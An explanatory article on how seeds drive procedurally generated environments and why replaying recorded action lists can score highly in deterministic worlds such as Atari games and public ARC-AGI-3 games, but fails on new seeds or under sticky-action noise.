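# Secret test seeds and the limits of replaying recorded demonstrations in procedurally generated environments

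## What are seeds, generated worlds and recorded demonstrations?

In procedural generation, a program creates game levels, maps or tasks that would otherwise be made by hand. The program builds each world from a number called the seed, and changing the seed usually changes the world. Researchers who train software to play games or steer simulated robots use these generated worlds to test what the software has learned. Software that only stores the moves that once won a level can win again if the level stays the same, but those moves tend to fail in a newly generated level. Testers therefore run the software on seeds that were not used in training, and some also keep those seeds secret from the people who built it.

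### Environments, episodes and policies

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. An *environment* is a program that simulates a situation in which something can act, such as a game, a maze, or a robot arm over a table. The *agent* is the human or software that chooses the actions.

Gymnasium is a Python library for reinforcement learning environments, and its base class, *Env*, has two main commands. The first, `reset`, puts the environment into a starting state and returns an *observation*, which is what the agent can see. The second, `step`, takes one *action* from the agent and returns the next observation, a number called the *reward*, and two flags. An *episode* runs from a reset until either flag is set. One flag is set when the episode ends as part of the task, such as when the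 agent reaches the goal or walks into lava, and the other when something outside the task ends it, typically a time limit.

One example is the wood-chopping task described in *General Information*, the guide to MineRL, a set of environments inside the video game Minecraft. The agent sees a colour image 64 pixels square. Each action sets nine controls, including forward, jump, attack and the camera angle. The agent earns a reward of 1 for each log, and the episode ends at 64 logs. The simulator also tracks much that the image doesn't show, such as the trees behind the agent, and its full description of the world is called the *state*.

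A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. The *score* of an episode is usually the sum of its rewards (researchers call this the return), or simply whether the agent reached the goal, and the score of a policy is its average over many episodes. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, let a policy use everything the agent has seen and done so far. Such a policy is *closed-loop* when each action does depend on what the agent has observed:

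aₜ = π(o₀, a₀, …, oₜ)

In an *open-loop policy*, the action depends only on the time step, aₜ = α(t). At step 12 the policy sends the action for step 12, regardless of what is on the screen.

### From a seed to a world

A pseudo-random number generator is a short calculation that repeatedly scrambles an internal value and outputs a number each time. The numbers look random, but the starting value, which comes from the *seed*, determines all of them. In Python, seed 42 gives 0.639, 0.025 and 0.275 as its first three numbers between 0 and 1, and the University of Vermont's teaching page *Using the seed* shows that setting the seed to 42 again produces the same three. Seed 123 gives 0.052, 0.087 and 0.407, as printed in the blog post *Python random module* (2017).

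The *generator* is the larger program that turns these numbers into a *world*, meaning one specific map, level or task instance. *Mini-BEHAVIOR* (2023), a benchmark of long tasks in a grid world, follows a typical order. It starts with an empty grid, adds walls and doors to divide it into rooms, puts furniture in the rooms, and then places objects on the furniture. Games add enemies in the same way.

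A toy generator shows how this works. It starts with an empty grid of five columns and five rows, the rows numbered 0 to 4 from the top. It puts the player in the bottom left corner and builds a wall down the middle column. Then it draws three numbers between 0 and 1, multiplies each by five and drops the fraction to get a row number. The first draw sets the row of a doorway in the wall, the second sets the row of a coin in the fourth column, and the third sets the row of an enemy in the fifth column.

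| | Seed 42 | Seed 123 |
|---|---|---|
| Doorway | 0.639 × 5 = 3.20, row 3 | 0.052 × 5 = 0.26, row 0 |
| Coin | 0.025 × 5 = 0.13, row 0 | 0.087 × 5 = 0.44, row 0 |
| Enemy | 0.275 × 5 = 1.38, row 1 | 0.407 × 5 = 2.04, row 2 |

With P for the player, # for wall, C for the coin and E for the enemy, the finished maps are these:

```
Seed 42         Seed 123

. . # C .       . . . C .
. . # . E       . . # . .
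. . # . .       . . # . E
. . . . .       . . # . .
P . # . .       P . # . .
```

The coin lands in the same cell both times because both second draws happen to fall below 0.2. The doorway is near the bottom under seed 42 and at the top under seed 123, so the route to the coin differs. Coincidences like this are common in small generators. The toy can build only 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 worlds, so any 126 seeds must include at least two that build the same world.

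The designer of an environment decides how much the seed changes. POGEMA is a grid environment in which several agents look for paths to their targets. Its guide, *Seeding*, shows three eight-by-eight maps generated from seeds 42, 7 and 256, and the obstacles, starting positions and targets differ between them. A user can also supply a fixed map. The seed then changes only the starting positions and targets, and if the map fixes those too, changing the seed has no effect.

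### The rule of determinism

The same program, with the same seed and the same actions, gives the same outcome. In symbols, the generator G turns a seed z into a world with a starting state s₀ = G(z), and the simulator computes each new state from the last one and the action:

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ)

The seed and the first action determine s₁ through f, the seed and the first two actions determine s₂, and so on to the end of the episode. The whole episode, including the score, is therefore a function of the seed and the list of actions. In the toy world of seed 42, the list "up, right, right, right, up, up, up" always takes the player through the doorway to the coin.

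Programmers routinely test for this. Gymnasium's environment checker resets an environment twice with seed 123 and compares the first observations. It then repeats the two resets, takes the same action after each, and compares the resulting observations, rewards and end flags. Observations in the form of numerical arrays may differ by about one part in 100,000, though even a difference that small triggers a warning. Rewards that are plain numbers must match exactly. An author can skip the comparison by declaring the environment nondeterministic. Because the checker tests only one step, a physics simulator with tiny discrepancies that grow over a thousand steps could pass.

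In practice, it is hard to make the same program generate the same world from the same seed on every computer. DCSS's *What is seeding?* describes how the developers of Dungeon Crawl Stone Soup, a dungeon game with generated levels, tried to make one seed give every player the same dungeon. The random number algorithm was easy, with a core of five lines. But one operating system might list the files in a directory in a different order from another, so that the same draw picked a different item. The C++ language does not fix the order in which a program calls the functions inside an arithmetic expression, and processors round some fractions differently. Each of these problems made the dungeons diverge, because the generator reads its numbers in sequence and a single extra or missing draw shifts all the later ones. In the developers' experience, a sequence that diverges at all "tends to diverge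 thoroughly and quickly".

Their older design also let the player's actions affect the map. Until version 0.23, the game drew random numbers for fights and level building from a single stream, and built each level only when the player entered it. One extra swing of a sword could therefore change every later level. The developers split the stream in two and added an option to build the whole dungeon in advance. A milder form of the same problem can arise in Gymnasium, where users usually supply a seed once and let later resets continue the same stream, so the second world depends on how many random numbers the first episode used.

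### A new world at the start, or noise along the way

So far all the randomness has come before the first action. Many environments add more while the episode runs. Suppose the toy enemy steps up or down at random after each of the player's moves. Seed 42 still gives the same walls, doorway and coin, but two episodes with identical actions can now go differently. The equation gains a term:

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ, εₜ)

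Here εₜ is the *in-episode noise*. An environment can have this noise, a choice of worlds, or both. NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, has both. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues, 2020) turned it into a research environment, with more than 50 generated levels to descend and many events that depend on chance.

On a computer, the noise is also pseudo-random. If the seed also fixes the stream that supplies εₜ, the noise repeats exactly and the environment is deterministic again. In one POGEMA mode, for example, every agent that reaches its target receives a new one, and the seed determines the whole sequence of targets in advance. Kirk and colleagues note that all noise could in theory be treated this way, as part of the seed, but they choose not to because nobody controls the noise in the real world. In their formalism, the seed is a "context" that picks the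 world and stays constant within an episode, while the noise is drawn afresh every time. That convention is more useful for judging recordings because it distinguishes a change of world from random variation within the same world.

### What a demonstration file holds

A *recording* is the stored list of actions from one past episode by a human or a program, such as the seven moves for seed 42. *Replaying* a recording means sending those actions again in the same order without observing the world, which makes replay the simplest open-loop policy.

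Researchers collect demonstration datasets mainly so that software can learn by imitation, but the datasets generally hold more than a list of actions. Minari's *Dataset Standards*, a general format for such data, stores the observations, actions, rewards and end flags of every episode. The seed is optional metadata. Leaving it out matters little for imitation, since a learner can work from pairs of observations and actions. It matters more for replaying an episode, because the file may contain every action but not the information needed to rebuild the world in which those actions worked.

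ManiSkill, a simulator for robot arms and similar machines, does the opposite. According to ManiSkill's *Demonstrations*, a standard file contains the actions and the simulator's state at every step, but usually omits observations to save space. A companion file lists the episode's starting settings, which the developers mark "Essential to reproduce the trajectory".

ManiSkill's *Reproducibility and Random Number Generation* explains why recordings keep both a seed and a state. The stored state includes positions, velocities and joint angles, but not object textures, the placement of fixed cameras or the stiffness of the robot's controller. The shapes and textures of objects depend on the seed, so restoring the state alone may put the wrong objects at the stored positions. The seed alone can also fail to reproduce the starting layout, because simulators often run many copies of an environment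 at once on a graphics processor (GPU) with one seed for the whole batch, and the layout then depends on how many copies are running. ManiSkill's solutions are to give each copy its own seed, or to load the objects from the original seed and then set the stored state.

Even a correct start does not guarantee a faithful replay. The tool described in ManiSkill's *Replaying/Converting Trajectories* can send the recorded actions and let the simulator compute the consequences again, which is replay in the sense defined above. The developers warn that this can fail in tasks that need high precision, or in which objects shift against the gripper, because the simulation is not perfectly deterministic. The tool can also force the simulator into the stored state at every step. This reproduces the episode exactly, but the actions no longer cause anything.

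Simulations on a CPU and a GPU also respond slightly differently to the same actions from the same start. To move a recording from one to the other, the developers suggest setting the first stored state, replaying the actions on the new hardware and keeping only the episodes that still succeed. A failed replay alone is therefore weak evidence that the world has changed. *Replayable episodes*, from another robotics framework, RoboVerse, was evidently designed with such failures in mind. It keeps the seed, the physics time step, the software versions and a digital fingerprint of every asset file the configuration names.

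### Training seeds, held-out seeds and secret seeds

*Training seeds* build the worlds in which an agent learns. Researchers keep *held-out seeds* out of training and use them only for the test. Kirk and colleagues use Procgen, a suite of games with generated levels, as their standard example. The agent trains for 25 million steps on 200 fixed seeds, and the test then draws levels from all possible seeds, so it can repeat some of the 200. For NetHack, Küttler and colleagues ask for the average score over 1,000 episodes on randomly chosen seeds that the agent has not seen. They forbid reloading saved positions or tampering with the random number generator during the test.

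A *secret seed* is a held-out seed that the agent's developers are not told. Holding a seed out stops the learning algorithm from practising on the test world, and keeping it secret also stops the developers from generating that world themselves, playing it as long as they like and storing the winning moves. The NetHack protocol does not require secrecy, and researchers can run the test themselves.

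Both measures aim at *memorised play*, which is success that rests on having met this particular world before. Replay is one form of it, and a trained policy that recognises a familiar level and responds with what worked there is another. The usual measure is the *generalisation gap*:

gap(π) = average score on training worlds − average score on held-out worlds from the same generator

A policy that averages 9 points on its training worlds and 4 on held-out ones has a gap of 5 points. The gap is misleading on its own, because a policy that presses buttons at random does equally badly on both, so its gap is about zero. Kirk and colleagues therefore use the test score as the main measure and the gap as a supplement.

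Memorised play is one kind of *shortcut*, a way to score well without the ability the testers want to measure. Other shortcuts can still work when the seed changes. In the toy grid, the coin is always in the fourth column, and a policy can exploit that in all 125 worlds without learning to search for a coin.

*General competence* is the ability to do well in unfamiliar worlds. The term needs a qualifier each time it is used, because a world can be unfamiliar in two ways. A held-out seed of the toy generator gives another grid with one wall, one doorway and one coin. A grid with two walls is unfamiliar in a stronger sense, because no seed of that generator can produce it.

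## When does replaying a recording earn a high score?

In a deterministic environment, replaying a recording earns the original score every time. The best fixed list of actions also scores as well as the best possible player, so a perfect score is not evidence that the player looked at the screen.

### Why a fixed list can match any player

Suppose a program plays the toy world of seed 42 as well as possible, reading the grid before every move. The world is deterministic, so the program receives the same grids in the same order every time and makes the same moves. Replaying a recording of those moves earns the same score without reading the grid.

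In symbols, let R(z; a₀, …, aₙ) be the score that a list of actions earns in the world of seed z, and let J(π; z) be the average score of a policy π there. If the policy makes no random choices, it produces a single list, and J is that list's score. If it sometimes picks an action by chance, it produces different lists on different occasions, and J is a weighted average of their scores. At least one of those lists must score as high as the average. An open-loop policy is itself a policy, so lists cannot do better than policies either. Therefore:

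max over lists R(z; a₀, …, aₙ) = max over policies J(π; z)

The equality depends on determinism. If there is noise within an episode, every action in the list has to be chosen before the noise occurs, while a closed-loop policy can respond to its effects. The best list may then score lower than the best policy.

The equality also covers only one world at a time, and it shows that a good list exists but not how to find it. There are too many lists to try them all. An Atari joystick allows 18 actions, and five minutes of play at a typical setting involves 3,600 choices, so there are 18³⁶⁰⁰ possible lists, a number with about 4,500 digits. In practice, people get good lists by copying a player who has already succeeded or by searching the same world over many episodes.

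### Copying a winner: the ARC-AGI-3 games

ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games for testing AI systems, is a recent case where copying works perfectly. As the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) explains in *ARC-AGI-3*, each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. The player can press one of five keys, undo a move or click a cell, though a game may allow only some of these actions. The games are turn-based, so nothing changes until the player acts. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. Ten members of the public try each game, and the Foundation keeps it only if at least two of them finish every level on their first attempt.

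The Foundation's quality checks rely on determinism. Before the Foundation accepts a game, software replays the developers' recordings of wins and losses to confirm that the same actions produce the same results. Another check builds a map of the game's states, in which each action in a given state leads to a single next state.

The score measures how few actions a player needs. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* counts every move that the player submits to the game, while reasoning steps and tool calls inside the AI system cost nothing. For each level, the formula compares the agent's count a with a human baseline h:

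S = min(1.15, h/a)²

The baseline is the action count of the "upper-median" person among those who completed the level, for example the third fastest of five. An agent that needs twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25% on the level, and one that needs ten times as many would score 1%. Official runs stop at five times the baseline, where the score is 4%.

Later levels count more. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the game's score and the last for 5/15. A game's score also can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so a player who finishes only the first four levels gets at most 10/15, however quickly they finished them. The final result is the average of the scores for all games.

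The paper's text and formula give different caps for a single level. The text gives a maximum of 115%, but the formula caps the ratio h/a at 1.15 and then squares it, which gives about 132%. ARC Prize introduced the higher cap in a rule change that raised it "from 1.0x to 1.15x human baseline", which fits either reading. The difference matters for an agent that is fast on some levels and slow on others. An agent that reaches the cap on the first four levels of a five-level game but takes twice as many actions as the human baseline on the fifth scores 96.5% under the formula and 85% under the text. An agent that matches the baseline on every level scores 100% either way.

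Replaying a recording suits this score because the score counts the moves a first-time player spends finding out what the keys do. Someone who already knows the game can skip those moves, and so can anyone who replays the fastest of several recordings. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* announced the release of 342 step-by-step human recordings for the 25 public games, nearly 14 per game.

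Along with the benchmark, the Foundation itself released a harness (the software that connects a player to the games) that scores 100% on all the public games by replaying human moves. This is one reason the official leaderboard never reports scores on the public games.

Official scores come from games that the public can't see. The Foundation uses 55 semi-private games to test commercial models over the internet, which carries a small risk of leaks, and 55 fully private games for its competition. When the benchmark was released in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% on the semi-private set. If every game had five levels, a player could score about the same by finishing only the first level, at human pace, in four of the 55 games. Newer models have since scored far higher.

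The 100% and the 0.50% come from different players on sets of games that aren't comparable. The hidden games are deliberately harder and use a wider range of rules, and the model played from what it saw, without a recording. The harness shows only that a program can get a perfect public score without understanding anything. In a hidden game, the same program has no recording to send. If it sent the moves from a public game, the keys would mostly do something else, and the moves would be little better than random. The Foundation aims for random play to solve a level no more than once in 10,000 tries, although it tolerates more luck on opening levels, one of which random play wins once in 355 tries.

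Developers at a studio set up by the Foundation design and program each of these games by hand. Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, a report on the studio, puts the total at 135. The secret is therefore the game rather than a seed, so it can include rules that no public game has. A secret seed would only give a new arrangement of objects under familiar rules. To check that two games differ, the Foundation asks whether one program could solve both while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions joined together. If so, the games are probably too similar.

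Determinism can still help a player in a hidden game if the player is allowed to search that game first. In a 2025 preview competition with three hidden games, the two best entries had no recordings to start from and had to find solutions by trial and error, exploring as many actions as they could. The winner, which scored 12.58%, used a neural network to predict which actions would change the screen. The runner-up, which scored 6.71%, built a map of the frames it had seen and the moves between them. Such a map is most useful when the same move from the same frame always leads to the same place.

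### Searching for a winner: Atari and the Brute

Researchers had found the same weakness a decade earlier in Atari games. The Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) lets software play dozens of games written for the Atari 2600, a home console of the 1970s. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2015) presented it as a way to evaluate AI that isn't built for one domain. A single learning program was supposed to do well in many games without being told anything specific to each. But it could practise every game at length before the test, so the test measured competence across games rather than in unfamiliar worlds.

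The Atari 2600 had no source of true randomness. Hausknecht and Stone (2015) explain in *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games* that many games instead contained a small pseudo-random number generator with its seed stored permanently in the cartridge. The game drew a number on every frame, including during the title screen. People take a slightly different time to press start, so each session began at a different point in the sequence, which varied the outcome.

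Software can start at the same frame every time. The ALE also contains code that gives each game a single starting configuration, so every game became a single deterministic environment.

Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, describe an algorithm called the Brute, which some of them had designed to exploit this. The Brute keeps a tree of everything that has happened so far. The root is the start of the game and each branch is an action and the resulting screen, so each node represents the complete history of one episode up to that moment.

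1. The Brute starts an episode at the root. At each node it usually takes the action with the highest known value, and occasionally a random one.
2. A random action may lead to a node that is not yet in the tree. No action has a known value there, so the Brute picks at random, and it goes on doing so until the episode ends.
3. The Brute adds the new episode to the tree and works backwards from its last step. The value of an action becomes the reward it earned plus the value of the best known action after it.
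4. The next episode starts at the root again and follows the best path found so far, including any improvement from the last episode.

The update in step 3 is:

q(h, a) = r(h, a) + max over b of q(h′, b)

Here h is the history so far, h′ is the history after action a, and an untried action counts as minus infinity. In a deterministic game, the Brute can repeat any result it has achieved, so one sample is enough, and q is a guaranteed minimum for what the action can lead to. If the game were stochastic, a good result might be luck, and an algorithm would need many samples to estimate an action's value.

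Suppose the first episode earns 100 points. The second follows it for 40 steps, then takes a different action and ends with 130. The Brute's best path now includes the new action at step 40 and is worth 130 points. If a third episode ends with 90, the best path doesn't change.

The Brute searches only a tiny part of the tree. Its chance of taking a random action at a node starts low and shrinks as it visits that node more often, so it concentrates on small changes to a few promising paths. Machado and colleagues argue that this suits most Atari games because a single action rarely matters much. But the Brute does not generalize between similar situations. If two sequences of moves lead to the same screen, it stores two nodes and learns about each from scratch.

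Machado and colleagues compared it with two learning methods that respond to the screen. Sarsa(λ) estimated the value of actions from hand-designed features of the image, and DQN (deep Q-network) made similar estimates with a neural network. Each method played 50 million frames of each game, roughly ten days of continuous play at normal speed. The scores are averages over the last 100 episodes of training.

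| Game | Brute | Sarsa(λ) | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 4,173 | 3,501 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 2,098 | 4,687 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 32.1 | 32.2 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 1,340 | 1,397 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 723 | 673 |

The Brute scored about twice as much as DQN in Asterix and Space Invaders, but it lost to both learners in the other three games. Its worst result was in Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a road full of cars. Random joystick movements rarely get the chicken across, which probably left the Brute with almost no successes to build on. A perfect list of actions certainly exists, since the game is deterministic, but the Brute didn't find it.

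These averages understate what replaying the Brute's best episode could score, because they include episodes in which it tried a random action and left its best path. Machado and colleagues also cite a much stronger result from the 2015 paper by Bellemare and colleagues, in which the Brute outperformed the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games. That comparison used a different evaluation protocol, so the two sets of results can't be combined. In both, an algorithm that cannot generalise from one screen to another competed with methods that researchers regarded as progress towards general agents.

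Hausknecht and Stone asked whether an agent that memorises many deterministic games should count as general. The Brute is general as a search procedure, since it can run on any deterministic game that allows enough practice, but each list of actions it finds works in only one world. Go-Explore, a later Atari system, also began by searching a deterministic game, but then trained a policy to cope with noise.

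### Sticky actions

Machado and colleagues wanted a change to the ALE that would defeat memorised lists without making the games harder for everyone else. They chose *sticky actions*, a form of in-episode noise. At every frame there is a fixed probability, the stickiness ς, that the environment repeats the action it executed last and ignores the one the agent has just chosen:

Aₜ = the agent's chosen action, with probability 1 − ς
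Aₜ = Aₜ₋₁, with probability ς

They set ς to 0.25. If the agent keeps asking for a new action, the action takes effect immediately 75% of the time, one frame late 19% of the time and two frames late 5% of the time. The probability of a delay of k frames is ςᵏ(1 − ς), though the paper prints this formula with ς and 1 − ς swapped. The average delay is a third of a frame, which a human player would hardly notice.

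The delays add up for a long list. Repeating an action has no effect if the agent wanted the same action anyway, so only changes of action are at risk. For 20 consecutive changes all to go through on time, the probability is:

0.75²⁰ ≈ 0.003

So a recording with 20 changes runs exactly as recorded about 0.3% of the time, and one with 100 changes about 3 times in 10 trillion. The chance of a good score can be higher, because some late changes are harmless and a recording can go slightly off course and still collect points.

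In the toy world of seed 42, the winning list is "up, right, right, right, up, up, up", which changes action twice. We are assuming for simplicity that each move takes one frame. If the first change comes late, the player goes up twice, ends one row too high and walks into the wall beside the doorway. If the second comes late, the player takes an extra step to the right, lands in the enemy's column and then moves up towards the enemy. The list succeeds only if both changes are on time, which has a probability of 0.75², or 56%. A player watching the grid would see either mistake and could correct it with a step back.

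Machado and colleagues repeated their experiment with stickiness 0.25 and got the following scores. Each percentage compares the score with the same method's score in the deterministic game.

| Game | Brute | Sarsa(λ) | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 308 (4%) | 3,411 (82%) | 3,123 (89%) |
| Beam Rider | 428 (38%) | 1,851 (88%) | 4,552 (97%) |
| Freeway | 0.0 (0%) | 31.8 (99%) | 31.6 (98%) |
| Seaquest | 81 (13%) | 1,204 (90%) | 1,431 (102%) |
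| Space Invaders | 148 (10%) | 583 (81%) | 687 (102%) |

In Asterix, the Brute's score fell from 6,909 to 308, while DQN's fell only from 3,501 to 3,123. The Brute went from first to last in both games it had won.

The Brute trained with sticky actions from the start, so this was not a test of old recordings in a noisy game. It could also store averages where an action had led to different results. It failed because a stuck action usually produces a screen that isn't in its tree at that point, and from there it has to play at random. After a few dozen action changes, almost every episode is new to it. DQN, by contrast, can treat a slightly different screen much as it treated a similar one before.

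Sticky actions can also lower the scores of other methods. Castro, Moitra and colleagues (2018) made them the default in *Dopamine*, a software package for Atari research. They found that sticky actions usually lowered the scores of DQN and of Rainbow, an improved version of it, although Rainbow seemed to do better with them in Space Invaders. Rainbow still outscored DQN when sticky actions were on. Changing several settings at once, including stickiness, considerably changed the ranking of four methods in Seaquest. Scores from before and after the switch to sticky actions are therefore hard to compare, even for agents that never relied on memorised lists of actions.

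### Random starts are a weaker defence

A simpler idea is to keep the game deterministic and vary only the start. Some researchers began each test episode with a random number of *no-ops*, frames in which the agent does nothing. Others used *human starts*, beginning each episode from a state picked at random from those a person had reached while playing. Either method disrupts a single recording because the enemies are no longer where they were when the recording began.

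But the game is still deterministic once the starting state is fixed. With up to 30 no-ops, for example, there are at most 31 starting states, each with its own best list of actions. An agent that can practise from all of them can store 31 lists and use the first few screens to tell which one it needs. This isn't strictly replay, since the agent has to look at the screen briefly, but it is still memorised play. Machado and colleagues judge that Brute-like methods perform well under both no-ops and human starts, though they give no scores for these cases.

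Another drawback of human starts is that someone has to choose the starting states, and the choice affects the scores. In Pong, a player who starts late in a game can't win the 21 points available from the beginning.

Hausknecht and Stone tested random starts and two kinds of noise on trained agents. The agents were neural networks from an earlier project that had used an evolutionary algorithm to train them to play Atari games. One version, memorizing-NEAT, evolved in fully deterministic games and was known to memorise sequences of actions. The other, randomized-NEAT, evolved in the same games with a 0.5% chance of a random action at each step. Without noise, memorizing-NEAT scored higher. Both versions then played 61 games under each of three conditions.

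In the first condition, each game began with between 0 and 499 no-ops. The memorising agent's score changed in every game but Pitfall, where it was zero both times. The randomised agent also did much worse, so Hausknecht and Stone concluded that the method might be too harsh. In the second condition, the environment sometimes replaced the agent's choice with a random action. Even a 0.5% probability drastically reduced the memorising agent's scores. In the third, the environment sometimes repeated the last action, which is essentially the sticky-action rule. This hurt the memorising agent as much as random actions did and had very little effect on the randomised one.

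The first result seems to contradict Machado and colleagues, who regard no-ops as a weak defence. But random starts work against a recording made earlier, and much less well against an agent that can practise on the whole set. Memorizing-NEAT evolved with one starting state per game and then faced up to 500 without any chance to adapt. The Brute keeps learning, so it can memorise what to do after each start if it meets the same starts often enough.

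Hausknecht and Stone ran each agent only once through the 61 games at each noise setting and reported normalised scores in charts, which show the direction of the effects more clearly than their size. Machado and colleagues' results for sticky actions, based on five to 24 training runs per method, are stronger evidence for the same pattern.

They also considered replacing some of the agent's choices with random actions, but this can ruin careful play. In Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes, and one wrong hop sends the character over the edge and loses a life. Sticky actions are less harmful in this game. An agent that has just hopped towards the edge can switch to doing nothing while still in the air, and the old action will probably have stopped repeating by the time the character lands.

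### Noise tests recovery in a familiar world

A player that does well with sticky actions can recover from small disturbances. If it ends up one step to the left of where it meant to be, it chooses its next action to suit that position. A replayed list of actions can't adjust this way, so noise is a good test for open-loop play. StarCraft researchers later found that some of their own test battles needed more randomness for the same reason.

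Adding noise doesn't test how an agent would do in an unfamiliar environment. The experiments above trained and tested DQN on Asterix, with the same objects, rules and starting state both times. A 25% chance of repeating an action changes when things happen but not the game itself.

In the toy grid, suppose a policy goes to row 3, moves right to the fourth column, then goes up to the coin. It is closed-loop because it checks the player's position before each move. If a sticky action pushes the player one row too high, the policy moves the player back down. With seed 42, it will reach the coin at almost any level of stickiness, given enough time. With seed 123, the doorway is in row 0, so the policy walks into the wall in row 3 and stays there. The policy has memorised where the doorway is with seed 42 instead of a list of moves, and adding noise can't show whether a policy has done this or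 looks for the doorway.

Sticky actions would probably stop the ARC-AGI-3 replay harness from scoring 100% on the public games, but they wouldn't stop a developer from studying those 25 games, working out each solution and writing a program that follows it and corrects any errors along the way. Keeping the test games hidden prevents that, at least until someone outside sees them.

Atari games offer few ways to test an agent in an unfamiliar world. Along with sticky actions, Machado and colleagues added access to the original console's switches for selecting modes and difficulty levels. Space Invaders has 32 versions (16 modes with two difficulties each), Freeway has 16, and Beam Rider and Seaquest have two each. Asterix, where the Brute did best, has only one, so an agent that has learned it can't be tested on a different version.

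## Why does a recording fail in a world it was not made in?

In a new world, some of a recording's moves are wrong, and replay can't correct them. How much harm they do depends on how much the worlds differ and whether the player can recover from a wrong move. For some generators, a single list of actions works in every world, but a recording of one successful run is rarely that list.

### Four players compared

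Suppose a test picks a seed z at random, builds its world and runs a player there once, with no in-episode noise. As before, R(z; a) is the score of a list a in that world, and J(π; z) is the average score of a policy π there. E is the average over seeds. The table lists four players from weakest to strongest.

| Player | Average score on new seeds |
|---|---|
| A recording r | E[R(z; r)] |
| The best fixed list | max over lists a of E[R(z; a)] |
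| The best policy | max over policies π of E[J(π; z)] |
| A player who knows the seed | E[max over lists a of R(z; a)] |

A recording can't beat the best fixed list of actions because it is itself a fixed list. The best fixed list can't beat the best policy because a policy can ignore its observations and send that same list. No policy can beat a player who knows the seed, because any policy ends up sending some list of actions in each world, and that player can send the best list for that world.

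The formulas for the best fixed list and for the player who knows the seed differ only in the order of "max" and "E", because the fixed list is chosen before the test picks the world, while the player chooses afterwards.

*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) defines a language-model agent's policy much as Kirk and colleagues do for other agents, so the ordering applies to language models too.

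The *value of observing* is the best policy's score minus the best fixed list's score. It is zero if every seed builds the same world, since a fixed list can match any player in a single deterministic world. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare call this the value of information and illustrate it with a two-game chess match. A player can play boldly, and win or lose, or timidly, and draw or lose. The comparison is the same, although the luck here is in-episode noise. Suppose bold play wins 45% of games, timid play draws 90%, and a tied match goes to one more bold game. The best plan fixed in advance wins 42.5% of matches. A player who looks at the score and plays timidly only when ahead wins 53.7%, so the value of observing is about 11 percentage points.

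Even the best policy usually scores less than a player who knows the seed, because the policy has to find out where it is. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) describes a robot with unreliable wall sensors in a maze of 20 rooms. The robot earns 4 points for a move that doesn't hit a wall and only 2 for stopping to check for walls. A robot that always knew its position would never check. Planning programs use the score of such a fully informed robot as an upper limit because it is much easier to calculate than the best score possible for a robot that has to rely on its sensors.

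### Ten junctions

A simple example is a corridor with ten junctions. At each one, the generator flips a fair coin to decide whether the correct turn is left or right, and puts up a sign pointing the correct way. A wrong turn ends the episode. The player scores 1 for getting past all ten junctions and 0 otherwise.

There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely worlds, and each has exactly one winning list of turns. Any fixed list, including a recording, therefore wins in only one of them, or about 0.1% of the time, so choosing a different fixed list can't improve the odds.

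Now take an agent that reads each sign correctly 98% of the time and turns accordingly. It gets through all ten junctions with probability:

0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82

No policy that reads the signs this accurately can do better, so observing adds about 82 percentage points to the win rate. A player who knows the seed wins every time, and the remaining 18 points are lost by misreading signs.

Some agents fall between these extremes and look only occasionally. *Optimal Limited Contingency Planning* (2012) studies plans that can branch on an observation at most k times, so a plan with k = 0 is a fixed list. In the corridor, an agent that reads k signs and guesses at the other junctions wins with probability 0.98ᵏ × 0.5¹⁰⁻ᵏ. Its chance of winning is 2.8% if it reads five signs and 42% if it reads nine. Each additional sign it reads almost doubles that chance.

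Both players win less often in a longer corridor, but the drop is much larger for the recording. With 20 junctions, a recording wins less than once in a million tries, while the sign reader still wins 67% of the time.

A recording's score also depends on the scoring rule. Suppose the player earns a tenth of a point for each junction passed before the first mistake. A recording gets past one junction on average, so it scores about 10%, a hundred times its score under the all-or-nothing rule. The sign reader gets past nine and scores 90%. A replay score of 10% on new worlds may therefore reflect partial credit for early junctions passed by luck.

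### Estimating the value of observing in a real game

We can calculate the best list and the best policy for the corridor, but nobody knows either for a complicated game. Researchers can instead train one agent that sees the game and one that doesn't, and compare them. *SMACv2* (Ellis, Cook and colleagues, 2022) made this comparison on the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a set of 14 battles in which each agent commands one unit against the game's built-in opponent. The starting positions and unit types in each battle never changed.

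The experiment compared closed-loop and open-loop agents trained with two learning algorithms, MAPPO and QMIX. The closed-loop agents received the usual observations. The open-loop agents received only the time step and a number identifying their unit, so they could learn what to do at each moment but couldn't respond to the enemy. With MAPPO, the two kinds of agent won equally often in several of the easier battles. In others, the open-loop agents did much worse but still won often. There were only four battles in which neither algorithm produced a good open-loop policy.

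The value of observing was therefore close to zero in the easier battles. Results from the harder ones are less clear, because an agent may fail to learn a good list even if one exists. In one battle, with two units against 64, the open-loop MAPPO agents learned nothing useful, while the open-loop QMIX agents did well. The gap between two trained agents is only an estimate of the gap between the best list and the best policy. Ellis and colleagues then built a version of the benchmark that varies the teams and starting positions between episodes.

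### A library of recordings

Someone with many recordings can do better than replaying the same one every time. Suppose each world of the ten-junction corridor has a different pattern painted on the first wall. A program can store the first frame of every recording, compare a new world's first frame with them, and replay the recording that matches without checking the screen again.

With recordings of 100 different worlds, the program recognises those 100 out of the 1,024 worlds and wins in each of them, so it scores 9.8%. Guessing in the unfamiliar worlds adds about 0.1 percentage points. With all 1,024 recordings, it would win every time, like a player who knows the seed.

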